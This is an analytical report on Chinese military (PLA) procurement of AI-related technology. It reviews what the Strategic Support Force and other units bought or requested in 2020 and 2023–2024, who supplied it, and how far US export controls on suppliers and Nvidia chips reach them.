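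"Harnessed Lightning" makes a similar leap with the Ground Force. In one chapter, the Ground Force's $900,000 order is for "drone swarm targets", which may be for troops to practice shooting at. In the appendix, what must be the same order, at $890,000, is for developing a drone swarm.

In June 2020 the SSF's academy for equipment command awarded AOSSCI Technology a $630,000 contract for a drone simulation and training center. "Harnessed Lightning" discusses the contract in its account of the SSF's autonomous vehicles, although a training center suggests that people would be flying the drones. AOSSCI also sells a flight simulator called X-Matrix, but it is unclear whether the SSF's center used it.

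The underwater purchases are harder to explain. In the summer of 2020, the SSF ordered autonomous underwater vehicles from Tianhe Defense. The company advertises an underwater reconnaissance system designed to detect submarines and claims it can dive below 200 meters. "Harnessed Lightning" includes a picture of a Tianhe vehicle that the SSF "likely" ordered, so the model is unconfirmed. An endnote also refers to an "expendable mobile ASW training target" (ASW is anti-submarine warfare), which would be a vehicle for sailors to practice finding. The SSF may therefore have bought vehicles for detecting submarines, practice targets, or vehicles for surveying the seabed.

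Only five contracts in the entire dataset were for autonomous underwater vehicles, though "Harnessed Lightning" also uses company advertisements, research papers and sea trials to argue that the PLA wants to erode the US advantage under the sea.

"Harnessed Lightning" also mentions the SSF in its discussion of predictive maintenance, which uses sensor data to forecast when a machine will fail. It reports that in November 2020 the SSF and the Ground Force awarded contracts to Wego, which makes medical devices and fault-diagnosis equipment, and Sucheon Technologies, which analyzes the sounds of machinery. It does not make clear which branch bought from which company.

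### What the PLA requested in 2023 and 2024

In the later requests for proposal (RFPs), Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA was interested in AI for every domain of warfare but did not request a major weapons system. Many of the RFPs had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was trying out prototypes.

Command and control accounted for only 15 contracts in 2020 but was a major subject of these requests. PLA units wanted decision-support systems, which gather information and suggest courses of action to commanders. Some would collect news, social media and business data to predict unrest or political tension. Another would control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants such tools partly because it distrusts the judgment of its own officers.

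For use in space, the PLA requested algorithms to calculate satellites' orbits, detect unusual changes in them and determine which way an object is facing. It also wanted satellites in low orbits to observe those in higher ones. These capabilities could help protect Chinese satellites or attack foreign ones. Probasco and colleagues note that the requests were short and that "algorithm" might mean ordinary orbital mechanics. The Chinese word for "target", 目标 (*mubiao*), may also just mean an object under observation. The researchers included the uncertain cases, so their collection has some of the same problems as the 2020 contracts.

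The maritime requests covered both the environment and the detection of ships and submarines. Some were for predicting underwater temperatures or mapping salinity, while others were for recognizing submarines from sonar data and helping torpedoes home in on them. Here too, some environmental requests did not explicitly mention AI. Probasco and colleagues included them because the data could support AI, and assumed a military or security purpose because the PLA was the buyer.

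The evidence on information operations is much more direct than the evidence from the university's clustering software. One RFP was for an "intelligent deepfake system" with a searchable library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. The system would let users replace faces in videos with samples from the library and generate new scenes with sound. Another RFP was for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet. The PLA also wanted tools to detect deepfakes, and a system that would use a large language model to gather information about people the PLA might try to influence.

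The Strategic Support Force also made clear requests for electronic warfare technology, including AI tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications, a library of algorithms for disrupting communications, and methods to counter an enemy's jamming.

The apparent shift from weather instruments and fiber switches in 2020 to deepfakes and satellite jamming by 2024 may reflect differences in the records rather than a change in what the PLA sought. Award notices are much terser than RFPs, so some of the 2020 contracts could have had equally detailed and sensitive requirements. The 2020 dataset may also have missed similar projects because they were secret or had not reached an award.

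Comparing the 2,857 award notices in CSET's earlier collection with the 9,000 or more RFPs from the same two years does not show what share of requests succeeded. The RFPs include early statements of intent, requests for price quotations and open tenders, so one project could appear several times. Some projects would also have reached an award after the collection ended in December 2024, and CSET has not matched individual requests to awards.

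The subject of a request does not reliably show who made it. In 2020 the SSF was buying underwater vehicles and ocean models, while the clearest order for a jamming drone came from the Ground Force. Deepfakes and satellite tracking seem to fit the SSF's missions, and submarine detection the Navy's, but Probasco and colleagues do not name the buyers, so the later requests cannot be assigned to the SSF or its successors.

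## Who supplied the equipment and what US export controls reached

Most suppliers in the 2020 contracts appear only once. The 331 contracts that name a supplier went to 273 different organizations, and Fedasiuk and colleagues found none that won more than four. Buying was much more concentrated, since CASC and the SSF together awarded 147 of the 343 contracts.

The maximum of four contracts per supplier may partly reflect how "Harnessed Lightning" counted suppliers. One of its categories is subsidiaries of state-owned companies, so two subsidiaries of the same group could count as two suppliers. A large group could therefore have won more than four contracts in total.

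### Private companies in the 2020 contracts

Fedasiuk and colleagues classified the suppliers by reading company websites and job advertisements and looking up owners on Chinese financial and due diligence platforms. They labeled a supplier a subsidiary if it described itself as one, or if a state-owned company, university or institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) appeared to own a majority of it. They counted 166 private companies, 67 subsidiaries of state-owned companies, 24 universities, six CAS institutes and 10 others.

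Private companies made up 166 of the 273 suppliers, or 61 percent. At one point, "Harnessed Lightning" mistakenly gives this as 61 percent of the contracts.

Of the 166 private companies, 108 had opened since 2010 and 63 since 2015. Most had fewer than 50 employees and less than $1 million in registered capital, the sum that shareholders commit to invest. The 108 companies opened since 2010 made up only 40 percent of all 273 suppliers, although Fedasiuk and colleagues write in their executive summary that most of the PLA's AI suppliers are private technology companies founded after 2010.

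Some of these companies also supplied the armed forces only indirectly. The records list a small firm that sold a sensor to a state-owned rocket maker as a military supplier.

CSET has not published a breakdown of the SSF's own suppliers. Its released data include the buyer and supplier for most contracts, so a reader could make one by researching who owns each company. Fedasiuk and colleagues clearly link nine suppliers to SSF orders, and all nine, including EverSec, Glaucus-Tech and Lyncon, are companies rather than universities or institutes. But they picked these orders as examples, and nine suppliers are too few to show whether the SSF relied on private firms more than other buyers did.

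### Who won repeatedly in 2023 and 2024

The newer award notices are a good test of the claim that private companies dominate. McFaul and colleagues found 1,560 organizations that won at least one AI-related contract, and researched the 338 that won two or more. They call a company a "nontraditional vendor" if it does not itself report state ownership. They credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent when the subsidiary named the parent on its website.

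| Type of repeat winner | Organizations | Contracts | Stated value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

(The 40 is what remains of the 338 after subtracting the other two groups. The 410 is an estimate from the average value and the share of contracts without a price.)

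Nontraditional vendors made up 72 percent of the repeat winners but won slightly less than half of that group's contracts and about a quarter of the money. State-owned companies averaged about 10 contracts each, and nontraditional vendors averaged three. Eleven of the 15 vendors with the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions with defense ties. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which makes military electronics, won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned company. iFlytek Digital, a speech recognition and data company, was the only nontraditional vendor to win at least 20.

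State-owned companies' lead over private ones in contract value is certain only among repeat winners. About 1,220 organizations won a single contract, and McFaul and colleagues did not classify them by ownership. Repeat winners account for $387.1 million of the $535.5 million in the whole collection, which leaves $148.4 million for the single-contract winners. If private companies won all of that, their total would be about $249 million, slightly more than the state-owned companies' total. Universities and state-owned companies probably won some of it, so the state sector likely still leads, but perhaps by less than the table shows.

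### Why private firms win more contracts but less money

Nontraditional vendors and state-owned companies tend to sell different things. McFaul and colleagues describe most nontraditional vendors as smaller companies that sell a narrow range of products for specific uses. One of the more successful, the satellite data company PIESAT, won $222,111 for a drone training simulator. An institute belonging to the state-owned CETC won $5.1 million to build a system for collecting and using large amounts of data. Research institutes run by state-owned companies won 121 contracts worth $132.9 million, more than half of the state-owned companies' total.

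Small contracts can still be worth pursuing. A company that completes one may gain subsidies, a better reputation, and access to nonpublic or invitation-only work. Military sales can also be more profitable than civilian sales, which face more competition.

McFaul and colleagues report that nontraditional vendors and research institutions each won 61 percent of the contracts they bid on, and state-owned companies won 63 percent. They take this as evidence that state-owned companies face real competition. This evidence is fairly weak, because the notices list only the three most competitive bidders and the comparison covers only organizations that had won at least twice. A new company's chances could be much lower.

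As in 2020, many of the private suppliers were young and small. Two-thirds of the nontraditional vendors were founded after 2010, and 208 of the 243 had less than $10 million in registered capital. Lyncon, which sold drones and simulators to the SSF in 2020, was one of these vendors and had three contracts in the newer data.

### How private the private companies are

The two studies distinguish state-owned from private companies differently. Fedasiuk and colleagues looked for majority owners, while McFaul and colleagues relied mostly on companies' own disclosures. A company that does not disclose its state shareholder could therefore count as a state subsidiary in the first study and a nontraditional vendor in the second. Because of this difference, the rise from 61 percent to 72 percent does not show that the private share grew, especially since the second figure excludes companies that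 won only one contract.

iFlytek Digital shows how hard some companies are to classify. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a large AI company with links to CAS, until 2021. iFlytek then sold its shares, but the new owners turned out to include iFlytek executives. McFaul and colleagues count iFlytek Digital as nontraditional because it reports no state owner.

Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker with six contracts, is another borderline case. It can reasonably be called private, but its founder had helped design fighter aircraft at a state-owned institute, and two regional governments invested heavily in it. Its sale of a combat drone to the Rocket Force is one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapons system.

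### What public notices leave out

Private companies probably have a smaller share of PLA contracts than the public notices suggest. The PLA publishes the notices partly to attract newcomers, and Probasco and colleagues found no major weapons systems among the requests. In the past, only state-owned defense companies could compete for most major weapons contracts, and the PLA usually awarded those without open bidding, so public notices contain little of this work.

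Some private firms have permission to do classified work, so not all secret contracts go to state-owned companies. But if private firms win a smaller share of secret contracts than of public ones, their share of all military AI purchases is lower than these figures suggest, though nobody outside the Chinese system can say by how much.

### Private companies and DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose language models are free to download and adapt. A supplier can build a military product on one of these models instead of training its own, which makes it easier for small firms to compete.

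Private companies won most of the PLA contracts for tools built on DeepSeek models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (autumn 2025). The study draws on a procurement platform where, over six months, the PLA posted dozens of notices requesting DeepSeek by name. The sample is small and, like CSET's data, biased toward public work.

One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company. Its defense contracts, worth tens of millions of yuan, are all for AI hardware, which it builds mainly on Huawei processors. These contracts are therefore better evidence of demand for Chinese-made servers than of the company's skill in adapting language models.

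In February 2026 the procurement department of the Cyberspace Force, one of the SSF's successors, banned 100 Trust from military bidding for a year because it had submitted false documents. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (Sun, 2026) argues that private firms win contracts because they work quickly and depend on the state for computing power, and that working quickly also tempts them to overstate what they can do. This explanation is plausible but relies heavily on this one company. The ban is also a good reason not to treat a contract award as proof that a supplier has the technology it promised.

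McFaul and Bresnick (2026), in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe what PLA units wanted from DeepSeek, citing requests rather than contract awards. In August 2025 one unit requested a system for translation, document writing and flight path analysis. Others asked for software to control groups of unmanned vehicles, a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions, and a model for use with propaganda systems.

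### Three US lists and 22 suppliers

The United States has banned arms sales to China since 1989 and normally refuses to license exports of technology relevant to national security to known Chinese military users. Fedasiuk and colleagues checked the 273 suppliers they identified against three further lists of specific organizations.

| List | US department | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce | Restricts exports to the named organizations |
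| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List | Treasury | Restricts American investment in the companies' securities |
| Section 1260H list | Defense | Identifies companies with links to the Chinese military |

Only 22 of the suppliers, or 8 percent, were on any of the US lists. Counting suppliers with a listed parent company raises the share to about one in six for one of the lists, judging from a chart in the study.

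The 8 percent figure fairly reflects how few suppliers the US government had named, but it is a poor guide to how many faced restrictions. Only the first of the three lists directly restricts exports, but the general rule on military users can apply to an unlisted company if the exporter knows who the customer is. There is also a separate Military End User List, which Silverado, a Washington policy organization, groups with the lists aimed at the PLA's modernization.

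The Commerce Department has since added more of the suppliers to the Entity List. In June 2022 it added the Shenyang Institute of Automation, which had won contracts from the Air Force and CASC in 2020. In March 2023 it added 4Paradigm, which had sold command software to the Ground Force. But most of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in the newer data face no US sanctions, according to McFaul and colleagues.

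Listing does not stop a Chinese company from selling to the Chinese military. The Shenyang institute won four more AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024, after it was listed. The CETC institute with the $5.1 million contract had been on the list since December 2022. The restrictions may have made the institutes' products worse or more expensive, but award notices cannot show whether they did.

Small suppliers are even harder to reach this way. Sun points out that the owner of a small company can close it, register a new one and carry on with the same staff. When most suppliers win only one contract, as they did in 2020, a list of past winners does little to predict who will win next.

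### Resellers, components and investors

US technology could reach the PLA through companies that were not on any US export control list. In August 2020, Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua won a contract to supply CASC with intelligent sensor equipment. A Chinese business directory describes the company as mainly a distributor of imported instruments, including those of the American manufacturers Agilent and Fluke. Fedasiuk and colleagues use it as an example of resale to a sanctioned buyer. That is likely, but the directory entry doesn't show what the company delivered to CASC.

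Glaucus-Tech sold the SSF a system for processing foreign-language text. The company used Nvidia processors in its products, including the Tesla P40, but the SSF's system may have used different hardware.

Some suppliers also had American investors. The venture capital firm Sequoia was the largest outside shareholder in 4Paradigm and had invested in EverSec, which sold the SSF a platform for early warning of cyberattacks. Export controls would not have covered these stakes, because an investor can help a company grow without giving it restricted technology. Investment restrictions could have covered them, but only if the US government had listed the companies.

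### From controlling buyers to controlling chips

CSET's follow-up study, *Silicon Twist* (2022), searched the same 2020 records for AI chips and identified 24 contracts for 97 chips. Nearly all were designed by the American companies Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi and made in Taiwan or South Korea. None of the seven vendors was on a US list of restricted users, and probably none of the 97 chips required an export license at the time. The study found no orders for high-end AI chips designed by Chinese companies.

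Ninety-seven chips would contribute little to training a large model, so the study is better evidence of a preference for American designs than of large-scale use. It also excludes chips inside finished products such as Glaucus-Tech's. CSET concluded that pursuing individual resellers would not work well and proposed controls based on a chip's capabilities, regardless of the buyer.

Since 2022, the Commerce Department has restricted China's access to the most powerful AI chips, according to C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade. The rules have changed several times since. In December 2025, the Trump administration opened a way for companies to get licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The government has also extended its controls to related computing and AI technologies, according to *Beyond Chips*, from the think tank American Action Forum. McFaul and Bresnick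 write that by April 2026, members of Congress had proposed dozens of measures to restrict China's access further, but Congress had not passed them.

The PLA kept requesting American chips after the controls began. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American hardware between 2023 and 2026, though a request does not show that the hardware arrived. They cite a military laboratory that requested 16 of Nvidia's restricted H100 chips in May 2025 for research on electromagnetic and infrared modeling. Another unit wanted to rent time on a supercomputer and required the supplier to offer Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

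John Costello of WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, also found restricted Nvidia chips in PLA procurement records. He reports that military buyers increasingly used intermediaries, shell companies and rented computing, and that American chips often appeared in the records disguised as part of "domestic" Chinese servers. If so, a supplier's claim to use Chinese technology is weak evidence that it does.

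Universities are another possible route. Tsinghua University, which won seven of the PLA's AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024, awarded contracts for Nvidia A100 and H100 chips between November 2025 and May 2026, according to WireScreen. A large university has many civilian uses for such chips, and nothing in these findings connects the chips to Tsinghua's military work.

In 2024 the US government put Sitonholy, a major Chinese seller of Nvidia and Intel processors, and three other companies on the Entity List for helping China's military (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. blacklists Intel's and Nvidia's key partner in China*). But gaps remain in how the government enforces its rules on resellers and distributors, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). CSET researchers also wrote in September 2026 that large-scale smuggling was undermining the controls.

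### Whether tighter controls would help

The case for tighter controls is that China still needs American chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* calls chip shortages the most significant threat to China's military AI ambitions. McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA uses models from commercial laboratories such as DeepSeek, which trained them on American-designed chips. Slowing those laboratories would therefore slow the PLA's AI work, even if the PLA bought no chips itself.

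The PLA's requests for Nvidia hardware show that at least some units want it, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the Chinese military doesn't need American chips and "simply can't rely" on them because of the security risk. Many other requests specify Chinese technology, so Huang may be partly right about where the PLA is heading.

The main argument against tighter controls is that they could speed up China's own chipmaking. Fedasiuk and colleagues raised this risk in 2021, but they also thought a serious shortage would probably slow the PLA. Sun thinks this is already happening, because private suppliers that cannot easily get Nvidia chips have turned to Huawei's and become more dependent on the state. The controls are probably only one cause, since the Chinese government was promoting domestic technology anyway. According to the Jamestown Foundation, PLA researchers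 also say DeepSeek's models need less computing power, which could make older or weaker chips more useful.

Chip controls would have made little difference to much of what the SSF bought in 2020, because weather instruments, fiber-optic switches and ocean models do not obviously need the most advanced AI processors. The controls matter more for the language models and large data systems in the newer requests.

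Restrictions on research would have other drawbacks. Of the 51 universities that won at least two AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024, an Australian research institute had rated 14 as medium or low risk for defense ties, and eight were not in its database. One of the low-risk universities, East China Normal, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles navigate. Many of the 51 also work with American and European universities. McFaul and colleagues warn that a blanket ban on these collaborations could damage American science, and they favor judging partnerships on the evidence. That would be slower and would depend on the PLA continuing to publish the notices that identify its suppliers.
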